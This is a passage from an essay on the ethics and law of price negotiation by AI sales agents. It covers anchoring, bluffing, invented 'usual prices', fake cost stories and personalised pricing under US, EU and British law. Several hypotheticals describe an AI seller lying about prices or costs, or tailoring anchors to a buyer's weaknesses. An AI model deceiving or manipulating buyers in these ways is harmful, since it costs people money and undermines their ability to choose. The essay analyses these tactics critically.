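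All 41 negotiations started at $45,000, and the final price averaged about $21,700, with a standard deviation of $11,300. About a quarter of the buyers failed to get the price below $30,000, while about a tenth got it below $10,000. One got the car for nothing, though current models would presumably not give it away. Because the opening price was always the same, the experiment can't show whether a lower one would have led to cheaper deals.

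Fu and colleagues describe a more recent experiment by Chen and Huang, in which people played shopkeepers and bargained with a language model over wholesale prices and quantities. The results mostly resembled those of bargaining between people, but the model got higher prices when the shopkeeper bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Flattery and appeals to fairness can't explain that advantage, because there was no conversation.

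Shen and Jin found that consumers adjust their counteroffers less when an algorithm makes the offer. The effect of trusting the algorithm was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, and casting doubt on the AI's infallibility reduced it. These experiments come closest to showing how the price an AI names affects people, but they compared algorithms with people, not high opening prices with low ones. The Osaka experiment by Fu and colleagues can't show the effect of a more ambitious opening offer either, because GPT-5.4 made almost the same opening offer every time.

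None of these studies isolates the effect of an AI seller's anchor or fairness appeal on the price a person pays. Experiments between people suggest that a high opening price would work for an AI too, but Vaccaro and Curhan call the evidence mixed on whether people respond to AI negotiators as they do to human ones. To test this directly, researchers could give buyers real money and a $500 limit for the camera, then have the same sales agent open at $480 with some and $620 with others. They could also keep the opening price fixed and vary only whether the agent says its costs have gone up.

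### When a satisfied buyer has still lost

A buyer can be satisfied with a purchase even if the seller deceived them into paying more. Suppose a seller would have settled for $420 for a camera but gets $470 by falsely claiming that it "usually goes for $700". A buyer who would have paid $500 still gains from the purchase, and buyers usually know better than an outsider what a camera is worth to them, so their satisfaction is some evidence that they benefited. But the false claim cost this buyer $50. It also made the purchase look like a $230 saving, so the buyer may report being more satisfied than if they had paid $420. The seller could therefore get a higher satisfaction score by deceiving the buyer.

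Satisfaction also depends on things other than the deal. Garvey and colleagues found that it depends partly on whether a disappointing offer comes from a person or an AI. In the book experiment, chatbot users enjoyed the experience more than search users did, but they were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

An AI sales agent may be unusually good at pleasing people while conceding little. Vaccaro and Curhan point out that AI agents can be very warm and very dominant at once, a combination few human negotiators can sustain. They leave open whether people would find such an agent skilful or unnatural.

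Returns and complaints are less subjective, and Tannenbaum reports that both stayed within limits set before the Javo trial. These measures would reveal many buyers who got the wrong product but miss most who paid too much for the right one, because a buyer whose camera works well has no reason to return it. Javo also had little chance to deceive buyers about prices, since a filter checked every price and discount it mentioned against the shop's data.

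Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Outcome harm is a change in belief or behaviour that goes against a person's interests. Process harm comes from bypassing a person's ability to reason, whatever the result. On this view, a seller can harm even a buyer who is happy with the deal, so high satisfaction scores don't rule out harm.

The buyer's opinion is a more useful guide to outcome harm once the buyer knows what happened. Salvi and colleagues came close to measuring this when they revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer of a dollar. In the camera example, a researcher could tell the buyer that nobody had ever paid $700 and that the seller would have taken $420, then offer a full refund. A buyer who chooses to keep the camera at $470 may still want back the $50 paid above the seller's minimum.

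## Where does legitimate bargaining end?

Suppose the camera's seller would take $420 but gets $470. Few people would say the seller had to reveal the $420, although the buyer could have saved $50 by knowing it. Most would object if the seller got the extra $50 by inventing a "usual price". Reasonable people disagree about tactics between these cases, such as bluffing about the lowest price one would accept.

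### Bluffing as part of the game

The best-known defence of bluffing is Albert Carr's 1968 Harvard Business Review article, *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* Carr compared business to poker, where players expect one another to bluff and don't think worse of those who do. He wrote that executives sometimes almost have to use "conscious misstatements, concealment of pertinent facts, or exaggeration", and that those who refuse put themselves at a heavy disadvantage (quoted in Kirkpatrick, 2002, *A Critique of “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*). In Carr's view, business has its own ethics, and the law sets the rules.

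Kirkpatrick replies that legal conduct can still be wrong and that business isn't a game. Kirkpatrick borrows a contrast from the economist Ludwig von Mises between a card player, who makes money by outsmarting an opponent, and a business, which makes it by supplying goods people want. Koehn (1997), in *Business and Game-Playing*, also calls comparing business to a game a false analogy.

The objection is stronger against Carr's picture of business as a whole than against bluffing over a price. Buyer and seller can both gain from trading the camera, but within the bargaining range every extra dollar for one comes from the other, as in poker. A more serious problem with the poker analogy is that poker players choose to play and know the rules. A shop that gives discounts only to people who haggle, as Nibble's merchants do, collects the full price from customers who don't know they can haggle.

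Carson (1993), in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, considers a seller who says that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price they will accept for a house, when they would take $80,000. This is a lie by standard definitions, because it is a deliberate false statement meant to deceive, but Carson argues that such bluffing typically isn't lying. This view is easiest to accept when both sides know that bluffing is conventional, since an experienced buyer doesn't treat "absolutely the lowest" as a guarantee.

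Alan Strudler defends these bluffs on other grounds, arguing that people who negotiate assume the risk of hearing them, and that a bluff can be a useful signal of roughly where a deal might lie. Sherwood (2025), in *An unreasonable assumption*, rejects both arguments. People can fairly be said to assume a risk only if they know about it and are free to avoid it. A tourist haggling over a souvenir roughly meets those conditions, but someone who needs a car to get to work and has never bought one does not.

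The shared convention that sellers bluff about their lowest prices does little to excuse the bluffing. If every buyer ignored these claims, sellers would gain nothing by making them. Bluffs make money from buyers who at least partly believe them, and those buyers are likely to be the ones who know the convention least.

### What makes influence manipulative

Theories of manipulation offer another way to draw the line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), some define manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, some as trickery, and others as pressure that falls short of coercion.

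Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, belong to the first group. They define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Anchoring fits this description well because people often don't notice it. Most of the estate agents who moved their valuations towards a listing price denied that it had affected them.

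Some manipulation is easy to notice. A sales agent might write, "I've spent an hour helping you, and now you offer $300?" The buyer can see what the agent is doing and may still feel guilty enough to offer more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for definitions of manipulation as hidden influence, using nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples.

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. An invented "usual price" gives the buyer a false belief. A very high opening offer can make the buyer focus on a number that deserves little attention. If the seller has no daughter, a story about paying for her course produces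 sympathy for a need that doesn't exist.

Noggle's account is easy to apply because it identifies what has gone wrong in the buyer's mind, but it does not easily cover plain pressure. A buyer who agrees to $480 just to end an unpleasant conversation may have no false beliefs. In the 2025 version, Noggle tries to cover such cases by treating the buyer's choice as a mistake too, because it goes against the buyer's own better judgement.

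In *Manipulation As Theft*, Sunstein (2022) gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. The first, from Kant's ethics, is that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The second is that it tends to make people worse off, because they usually know more about their own lives than the outsiders who displace their choices. The camera buyer, unlike the shop, knows whether a better lens is worth skipping a holiday.

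*The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (Sunstein, 2025) argues for a moral right not to be manipulated and says that manipulation is sometimes a form of theft. The comparison fits best when a buyer pays more than the product is worth to them. It fits less well when a trick only changes how the buyer and seller divide the surplus, because the surplus belongs to neither of them until they agree on a price. The trick may still be wrong, but the buyer has lost a better deal rather than something they already owned.

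Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a view, defended by Marcia Baron, that manipulation is presumed wrong but that this presumption doesn't apply in some settings, such as games and athletic contests where people expect trickery. Someone who holds this view can agree with Carr about two dealers haggling at a camera fair but disagree with him about a shop and its customers.

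### What the buyer values and what the buyer gets wrong

*Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (Bar-Gill, 2019) offers an economic test. The most someone will pay for a good depends on what they want and what they believe, and some of those beliefs are false. Bar-Gill imagines two people who would get the same benefit from a health club and would each go at most once a month. One of them knows this, but the other expects to go every week and so is willing to pay more.

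The same can happen with the camera. Suppose two buyers would each pay up to $500. The first will use it every weekend and values it at $500. The second also expects to use it every weekend but will use it only twice a year, and would value it at only $400 if they knew that. The shop would sell for as little as $300, and its software works out that each buyer will pay $500.

At a price of $490, the shop gains $190 from each sale. The first buyer gains $10. They may resent that the shop has taken nearly all of their surplus, but the price reflects what the camera is worth to them. The second buyer loses $90, because they pay that much more than the camera is worth to them.

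Mistakes like this can also lead to sales that shouldn't happen. Suppose a third buyer values the camera at $250 but believes it is worth $350, and pays $340. The shop gains $40 and the buyer loses $90, so the trade leaves them $50 worse off overall. When buyers judge value correctly, personalised prices take surplus from them but still let everyone who values the good above its cost buy it. Bar-Gill argues that this advantage shrinks, and may disappear, when buyers overestimate the good's value.

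As Bar-Gill points out, a seller needs to know only the most each buyer would pay, not whether that amount rests on a mistake. Profit-seeking software can therefore charge people for their mistakes without anyone telling it to look for them. Bar-Gill also expects overestimates to be more common than underestimates, because sellers have good reason to encourage overestimates and correct underestimates.

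The test doesn't cover every tactic. A seller that would take $420 could falsely claim that it can't go below $470. That lie could cost the first buyer $50, even though the buyer is right about what the camera is worth.

The test also assumes that each buyer has a true value to compare with the price. If Ariely and his co-authors are right that people have only a range of acceptable prices in mind, a buyer may have no exact figure to be wrong about. The test works best for factual mistakes, such as misjudging how often one will use the camera.

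### Four questions about a tactic

Each of these positions suggests a question about a sales tactic. If manipulation is trickery, one can ask whether the seller's claim is true. If the problem is hidden influence, one can ask whether the tactic would still work if it were explained to the buyer. Carr's comparison with poker raises the question of whether the buyer could use the same tactic. The philosopher Joel Rudinow counted playing on someone's supposed weakness as manipulation, and Susser and colleagues take a similar view of online manipulation, so it also matters whether the tactic targets a known weakness.

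A tactic survives explanation if a buyer who knows how it works could still see it as a fair way to deal with them. It is not enough that the tactic still works, because an anchor can keep influencing people after they learn about it. Huang's students, for example, kept responding to an "original price" that they knew had no effect on their earnings.

| Tactic | Is the claim true? | Would it survive explanation? | Could the buyer do the same? | Does it target a known weakness? |
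|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence about one's limit | No claim made | Yes | Yes | No |
| High opening offer | No claim made | Usually | Yes, if they know they can haggle | A general one, anchoring |
| Staged concession | Gives a false impression | No | Yes | The urge to return a favour |
| False "lowest price" | No | Only between experienced hagglers | Yes | Usually not |
| Invented usual price | No | No | Rarely | Poor memory for prices |
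| Invented cost rise | No | No | Only loosely | The sense of fairness |
| Anchor chosen from the buyer's bias profile | No claim needed | No | Almost never | Yes, this buyer's own |

Refusing to reveal a price limit is the easiest bargaining tactic to defend. Kirkpatrick argues that neither side has to disclose its limit, because each has a right to privacy. A seller can say, "I don't discuss my lowest price," and keep to that with everyone. This weakens the excuse that sellers have to bluff to protect themselves, especially for an AI seller, whose owner could instruct it to give the same answer every time.

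A high opening offer is also acceptable in most cases. A seller could admit, "I'm asking $620 because people who start high usually get more," and an experienced buyer would shrug and offer $300. It stops being acceptable if the buyer doesn't know the price is negotiable. That buyer assumes the camera costs $620 and thinks the only choice is whether to pay it.

The staged concession is harder to judge. A seller who comes down from $620 to $480 may not have said anything false, and buyers can also make sham concessions by starting absurdly low. But the tactic depends on the buyer thinking that the seller has given something up. It would fail if the seller said, "I never expected to get $620, so you don't owe me anything." The tactic seems tolerable between people who haggle regularly, but much less so if the agent adds that it is making a special exception.

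A false "lowest price" claim is worse, because it is plainly untrue. In Kirkpatrick's view, a seller who falsely says "You won't find a lower price" has victimised the buyer, but a buyer may lie about the most they would pay if the seller is bluffing to make them reveal it. On that view, the trained buyer's claim that it could "go no higher" might count as self-defence, since the seller was bluffing too.

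A better reason to treat this lie as less serious than an invented "usual price" is that it gives the buyer no reason to think the camera is worth more. It can push the buyer closer to the most they were already willing to pay, whereas an invented usual price can raise that limit. The buyer can also test this lie by walking away. But a seller can easily combine the two lies. A buyer who hears "I can't go below $470" will probably ask why, and the seller may then invent a supplier, a rival offer or a usual price.

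An invented cost rise is illegitimate for much the same reasons as an invented usual price. Buyers can do something similar by falsely pleading poverty, but that doesn't make either lie acceptable. False cost stories also hurt honest sellers. The Canadian telephone surveys suggest that people accept price increases when a seller's costs really have gone up. Buyers who hear enough false stories about suppliers will be less willing to accept a real increase.

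The last tactic may involve no false statement. Suppose a shop's records suggest that one customer usually pays close to the first price they see, while another ignores it. The shop's AI agent opens at $620 with the first customer and $480 with the second, for the same camera. Both are ordinary offers, but almost nobody would accept the explanation, "We started higher with you because you are easier to sway."

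Bar-Gill quotes the law professor Ryan Calo's warning that firms will learn where each customer fails to look after their own interests, and will profit from it. Bar-Gill also cites a model by the economists Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi in which banks charge higher overdraft fees to customers who underestimate how likely they are to overdraw. Shops probably can't yet tailor anchors to each customer in this way, since Röseler and colleagues found that existing tests can't reliably measure how easily a person is anchored. A shop with years of records of one customer's haggling might measure this better than a short test does, but that is a guess.

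### The case for leaving hagglers alone

One objection is that sellers have to name some number and any first number can act as an anchor, so it seems odd to blame them for choosing one that helps them. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defence of "nudges" (subtle influences on people's choices) with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to push a rival candidate out of the door on purpose.

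The story shows that an unavoidable kind of influence can still be wrong when someone uses it deliberately. It doesn't show that a high opening offer is like pushing someone off a train, because a buyer can make a low counteroffer, whereas the job candidate has no chance to respond. The objection is right that no sensible rule could ban anchors altogether, but sellers can choose whether the numbers they use are informative. For example, the $450 that similar cameras fetched last month is an anchor that the buyer has good reason to consider.

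Some would say that buyers have no grounds for complaint because they bluff too. That is reasonable between two dealers with similar experience. But most people buy a camera every few years, while a shop may sell hundreds a week, so the two aren't equally good at bargaining even if both are allowed to use the same tactics. A buyer who has told the truth throughout can also still complain, even though other buyers lie.

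Mutual bluffing can hurt both sides too. Suppose the seller would take $420 but claims a limit of $470, and the buyer would pay $450 but claims a limit of $430. Any price between $420 and $450 would suit them both. But if each believes the other, they will think no deal is possible and lose a trade worth $30 between them. This counts against the idea that bluffs are useful signals, though skilled hagglers may see through them and find a deal anyway.

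The strongest defence of haggling is that it can help people with less money. A student with only $350 can't buy the camera if the shop charges everyone $480, but if the student can haggle, the shop might sell it for $340 and still make a profit. Bar-Gill makes a related point about personalised prices. A student who values the camera at $450 but has only $350 gains $110 by paying $340, even though that is almost all the student can afford. When richer people are willing to pay more, personalised pricing can shift money from richer buyers to poorer ones.

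Bar-Gill notes that this benefit is weaker when buyers misjudge value. If the student overestimates the camera, which is really worth only $300 to them, the "affordable" price leaves them $40 worse off. Haggling may also favor confident buyers over those in need. Shen and Jin found that trust in an algorithm discouraged counteroffers more among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, so an AI seller might give its biggest discounts to the people who need them least.

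This argument supports flexible prices, but it doesn't justify inventing a usual price. The shop can truthfully offer the student a discount, such as "$340 with a student card," without telling anyone that the camera usually costs $700.

### What changes when the seller is an AI

Inventing a cost increase is wrong whether a shopkeeper or a program does it. But some milder tactics are acceptable only because of what buyers expect and how they can respond, and an AI seller may change both.

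Buyers may not expect software to bluff, since Shen and Jin's participants thought of an algorithm as precise and well informed. Someone who laughs off a stallholder's "I can't go lower" may take the same words from a shop's AI as a calculated limit. If so, the shop can't say that the buyer knew bluffing was customary and accepted the risk. This is a good reason to judge a false "lowest price" more harshly when it comes from an AI seller, at least until buyers learn that AI sellers bluff.

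Scale makes it easier to choose tactics without caring whether they are honest. A market trader usually knows when a story is false, but a program can try 50 phrases on thousands of buyers and keep the one that earns the most without checking whether it is true. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, wrote that manipulators are interested in reasons as "causal levers" rather than as justifications, which is a fair description of how such a program uses words. Scale can also take away the buyer's alternatives. If most camera shops use the same model with similar instructions, a buyer who walks out of one will hear the same bluff in the next.

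An acceptable tactic could become unacceptable when an AI seller bases it on memory of a buyer's past behavior. An opening offer of $620 is ordinary haggling if the agent makes it to every buyer. It becomes the last tactic in the table if the agent chose it because this buyer made concessions after a high opening offer in March. The buyer can't tell the difference, and has no comparable record of how the shop has treated other people. An agent can also use memory legitimately, such as to remind a returning customer that the lens they already own won't fit. The distinction depends on whether the seller uses what it knows to serve the buyer's preferences or to profit from their mistakes.

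It is less clear how much the absence of shame matters. A clerk might be too embarrassed to lie to a nervous first-time buyer, and a program has no such embarrassment. But shame hasn't stopped people from lying about prices, and Carr's article offered executives a way to feel comfortable about it. An owner can also check every message a model sends for false claims and train the model not to make them, which is hard to do with staff on commission. An AI seller could therefore be more honest than the clerk it replaces, but if its owner rewards only profit, it has neither shame nor a rule to hold it back.

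Some philosophers would say that a program can't manipulate anyone, because manipulation requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a nearly identical case, in which an algorithm tries variations of a web page and keeps whatever increases purchases. One could drop the requirement of intent, or say that software manipulates only in a loose sense. Michael Klenk suggests instead that manipulating people means influencing them without caring whether the method shows them good reasons.

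For sellers, it is most useful to look at the owner. Baron argues that a person can manipulate by pursuing an aim while being reckless about how they achieve it. A shop owner who tells an agent to maximise profit, never reads its conversations and keeps the money fits that description. The owner may not have known that the agent was telling buyers the camera usually goes for $700, but could have found out by reading a few messages.

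## Which of these tactics are illegal?

In the United States, the European Union and Britain, it is illegal for a business to invent a "usual price" when selling to consumers, but an ambitious opening offer is legal. The legality of most tactics between these two depends on general laws written without AI in mind. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that mislead or pressure consumers into decisions they would not otherwise have made. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 keeps most of that directive's substance and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

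### Former prices

In its *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* (1967), the FTC illustrates a false bargain with a fictional retailer, John Doe, who buys fountain pens for $5 and normally sells them for $7.50. He raises the price to $10 for a few days, not caring that hardly anyone will buy, and then advertises pens that "were $10" for $7.50. The bargain is false because $7.50 was already his regular price.

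Under the Guides, a former price is genuine if the shop openly offered the goods at that price in good faith, for a reasonably substantial period in the recent course of its business, even if nobody paid it. If a camera sat in the window at $700 for two months without finding a buyer, the shop may say that it was asking $700, but not that the camera "usually goes for $700", because that implies sales.

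Comparisons with other sellers' prices have to be representative. If a few small suburban shops charge $15 for the pen and all the big ones charge about $7.50, advertising a "retail value" of $15 is deceptive. Advertising a manufacturer's list price is also deceptive if it is well above what buyers in the area pay in substantial numbers. The outlet-only goods in Ngwe's study, with list prices that nobody had ever paid, would be hard to defend under this standard.

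The Guides interpret Section 5 and don't specify how many days count as a reasonably substantial period. They also depend heavily on the seller's purpose, which is awkward to apply when software sets the prices. In Agrawal and Tang's example, a shop charges $63.94 for memory cards during the first 30% of a long selling period and $46.30 afterwards. People buy plenty of cards at the higher price, so it is probably genuine, even though the software set it partly to make the later price look good. If a program learned to spend three days posting a price that almost nobody would pay, it would be repeating Doe's trick, whether or not anyone had planned it.

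In the EU, Article 6a of the Price Indication Directive requires traders who announce a price cut, whatever their purpose, to state the lowest price they charged during at least the previous 30 days. Suppose a shop sells the camera for $450, raises the price to $650 for three weeks and then returns to $450. The lowest price in the past 30 days is $450, so the shop has no reduction to announce. To advertise a $200 saving, it would have to charge at least $650 for the full 30 days and lose sales.

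The German supermarket chain Aldi Süd tried to satisfy this rule in small print. It advertised bananas at €1.29 as 23% off an earlier price of €1.69, and added that the lowest price of the past 30 days had been €1.29. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a trader must calculate the advertised percentage from the 30-day low, which made the discount on the bananas zero. The same leaflet promoted pineapples at €1.49 as a "price highlight", although they had cost €1.39 within the past month.

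An AI seller can still avoid the 30-day rule in several ways. The rule applies to goods, so it doesn't cover air fares. It also doesn't cover comparisons with a manufacturer's recommended price, or reductions given to a single customer, such as haggled discounts and most personalised coupons. And a seller willing to charge the high price for a month can lawfully advertise the cut. The memory-card shop loses revenue while its price is high but more than makes up for it over the whole period.

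Pricing practices that the 30-day rule doesn't cover can still fall under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under Article 6 of the directive, a practice can be misleading because of its overall presentation even if every fact in it is correct. This might cover the Amazon pattern described earlier, in which a list price appeared beside a vacuum cleaner just as the selling price went up.

British legislation sets no fixed period, only a general test of whether a comparison would mislead the average consumer. *Pricing information*, a guide for British businesses, advises comparing with the most recent price that was available for at least 28 days in a row and avoiding prices from more than six months ago. The lower price should ideally not run for longer than the higher one did. By that advice, a shop that sold the camera at $650 for a month should stop advertising that earlier price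 after about a month at $450.

### What a seller may say while haggling

A buyer who sues for fraud generally has to show that the seller made a false statement of fact, that the buyer reasonably relied on it, and that doing so caused a loss. A claim like "I can't go below $470" tends to fail this test because a seller's limit is a state of mind that can change during the conversation, and courts have generally assumed that a sensible buyer doesn't take such a claim at face value.

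The clearest written statement of this attitude is in the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct for lawyers. Rule 4.1 bans false statements of material fact to others. Its official commentary says that, under accepted conventions of negotiation, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. The rule binds only lawyers, but it shows how much of the tolerance for bluffing comes from convention.

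A false claim about another offer is different because whether the offer was made is a matter of fact. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had obtained a higher rent by inventing a rival's bid for the premises. The same reasoning applies to a seller who falsely claims to have paid $430 for the camera, but courts have treated such lies less consistently, and some older American decisions excused them as sales talk.

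Consumer law has no exemption for haggling. The EU directive bars traders from misleading consumers about, among other things, how they calculated a price, whether the buyer is getting a particular price advantage, and their motives. A shop whose agent blames an imaginary supplier for a $40 increase could break the law by misrepresenting how it calculated the price. The invented story about paying for a daughter's course looks like a false motive.

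The directive also blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, with no need to show that they were likely to influence anyone. A trader may not falsely say that an offer will last only a very limited time to get an immediate decision. It also may not give materially inaccurate information about market conditions to make a consumer buy on terms worse than normal market terms. This second ban seems to cover an agent that writes "these go for $700 everywhere" and then sells the camera above its market price.

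Another entry on the list bans explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if they don't buy. The ban applies even if the statement is true, so a shop in the EU could not lawfully let its agent plead for a sale by saying the shop was about to close.

The false "lowest price" is the uncertain case. If a shop's agent says it can't go below $470 when its instructions allow $420, the buyer may pay $50 more. Consumer law is meant to prevent sellers from changing buyers' decisions in this way. The shop would argue that the average consumer expects sellers to bluff, but that argument is weaker for an AI seller than for a market trader, because buyers may not expect software to bluff. A cautious shop should treat the bluff as a legal risk.

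The EU and British consumer rules don't apply when the seller is a private person, as the man whose Muse agent sold his keyboard presumably was. If his agent had invented a rival offer, the buyer could have relied only on the ordinary law of fraud and misrepresentation, and few people would go to court over a keyboard.

### Prices set from personal data

On 19 August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on personalised pricing, which it defines as using personal data to set prices according to what a company believes an individual will pay. The FTC concedes on the proposal's first page that Congress has not given it the power to ban the practice "in all circumstances", as InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* notes. It therefore relies mainly on its power to act against deception.

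Under the proposal, a business that personalises a price should clearly disclose that it has done so, and on what basis, if buyers reasonably expect the price not to vary with their personal data, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The FTC reasons that people who think everyone sees the same price decide differently about where to shop and whether to compare prices. It accepts that buyers expect prices to vary with supply and demand, even from one neighbourhood to the next, as ride fares do.

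Under this approach, the duty to disclose might weaken as personalised pricing spreads, because once everyone knows about the practice, buyers can no longer reasonably expect uniform prices. Haggling makes the test even harder to apply. Someone who haggles with a shop's agent expects to pay a different price from the next customer, but doesn't expect that price to depend on how readily they gave way in an earlier negotiation.

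The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal, and comments closed on 25 September, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*. The proposal is not final, and even a final version would only announce how the agency intends to apply Section 5, without creating a new offence. The agency announced in October that it was still gathering facts from airlines and other companies (FTC, 2026).

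Several states and cities have gone further:

| Place | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Requires a notice that an algorithm set the price using the buyer's personal data | In force since November 2025 |
| New York State | Bans such pricing online and in shops, with some exceptions | Approved by lawmakers in June 2026 |
| Maryland | Stops large food shops and delivery services from using personal data to charge a shopper more | Enacted in 2026 |
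| Seattle | Bans surveillance pricing | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Bans it online and in shops, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Passed by the council on 12 November 2026 |

The New York City Council voted 44 to 5 to ban surveillance pricing, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). The bill covers pricing that relies on personal data, including a shopper's demographics, credit, browsing history and past purchases, according to *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026). The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, welcomed the vote. The privacy group EPIC was still urging him to sign the bill when it published *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*.

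The EU requires online sellers to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. Its data protection law also requires transparency about automated decisions. But the law firm Osborne Clarke notes that this requirement applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and an extra $50 on a camera may not qualify.

Nobody has settled how rules like these apply to a sales agent. If the agent opens at $620 because the shop's records show that this customer usually gives way, it has used purchase history to set a price, which seems to be what New York City's council wanted to stop. If it opens at $480 with everyone but concedes less to a buyer who mentions a wedding on Saturday, it has also used personal information, but in the same way as any market trader who listens to a customer.

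### Would a ban end useful discounts?

Supporters of a ban think disclosure warns buyers but gives them no way to act on the warning. Labels also did little to protect readers from the persuasive chatbots in the book experiment. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, who worked to get the New York City bill passed, told Smalley that eight million people would no longer have to guess whether their search history, or what they hover over online, affected the price they saw. The council cited an investigation in which Target's app showed a television at $499 to shoppers inside a store and $599 to those in its car park.

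BEUC (2026), the federation of European consumer groups, wants to ban any personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities and to prevent pricing based on tracking or profiling except in some cases. The first demand addresses exploitation more directly, because a price based on profiling does not necessarily mislead anyone.

The best argument against a general ban is that many people would pay more under it. In Dubé and Misra's field study, most consumers would have paid more with a single price, although consumers as a group would have been better off. Truth on the Market's *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026) objects even to the FTC's milder approach, which it calls one-size-fits-all, and favors regulatory restraint.

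New York City's bill would ban personalized pricing but exempt discounts that are "legitimate and transparent", including loyalty schemes, two-for-one deals, and reductions for students and veterans. The student who pays $340 with a student card would keep that price, but the customer who is quietly offered $330 because software predicts they won't pay more would probably lose the offer.

The exemption will be hard to apply, because any difference in price can be described as a discount. A shop could list the camera at $500, then give one customer $20 off and another $170 off. They would pay $480 and $330, the same as with openly personalised prices, but Kahneman and his co-authors found that buyers resent not getting a discount less than paying a surcharge. The home decor retailer that emailed 12% coupons to customers it expected to buy anyway is a realistic test case. Those customers knew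 they had a coupon, but not that other customers' coupons were worth 20%. How much the ban changes could depend on whether such a coupon counts as transparent.

A narrower law might ban using data to find customers who overestimate a product or rely too heavily on the first price they see, which would preserve most discounts. But it would be difficult to enforce because, as Bar-Gill's point about willingness to pay implies, software can charge people for their mistakes without recording that they made one. Broad bans are cruder, but an investigator can more easily check whether a shop used purchase history than whether it exploited a bias.

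### Laws against manipulation

The EU's AI Act contains the only ban here aimed specifically at manipulation by AI. Article 5, in force since February 2025, forbids some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

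An agent that lies about a camera's usual price could meet every condition except the last, significant harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, significant harm can be financial, but for most people an overpayment of $50 is not significant, though a ruinous loan might be. A regulator could also make the plausible but untested argument that taking $50 from each of a million buyers significantly harms a group, since the article mentions groups as well as individuals. The Act's preamble protects ordinary haggling by saying that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

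The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires only that a practice be likely to distort consumers' decisions materially, not that it cause significant harm. Its benchmark, an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, has long reassured sellers. In November 2024, in a case about loans and insurance sold by the Italian lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice held that such a consumer can still have cognitive biases that impair decisions. But it declined to treat the lender's framing of its offer as unfair in all circumstances. A regulator may now use the evidence on anchoring, but it has to show that the particular practice was unfair and likely to change what people bought.

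The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would forbid traders to design or operate online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal would blacklist ten deceptive designs, and the Commission could add others without new legislation. Its targets include fake claims that a product has almost sold out, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026).

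Article 10's wording suits buttons and pop-ups better than conversation, but it could well cover what a sales agent writes, because a chat window is an online interface and the shop that runs the agent operates it. A list of forbidden designs is of limited use, though, against an agent that composes each message afresh and can express the same false urgency in many ways, so the general ban would matter more than the list.

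Article 13 of the proposal would ban personalised pricing based on profiling only where it is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find this out, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A shop might therefore escape the ban if its software charges confused elderly customers more without labelling them as elderly or confused.

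Whether these tactics are illegal depends largely on who counts as vulnerable. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the draft act's recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, not just age or disability. However, the draft requires a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, describes vulnerability online as situational, brought on by things like money worries, exhaustion or loneliness. A tired shopper who needs a camera by Saturday is vulnerable in that sense but would probably not meet the draft's standard.

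The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and it would not apply until 12 months after it entered into force.

### Tactics that no rule reaches

A seller may open at $620 because experience shows that people who hear $620 pay more than people who hear $480. A buyer who overpays as a result cannot complain of a false statement, because the opening price is not a statement about other sales or the seller's costs. In most cases, the buyer also cannot complain that the seller did not disclose that it would take $420.

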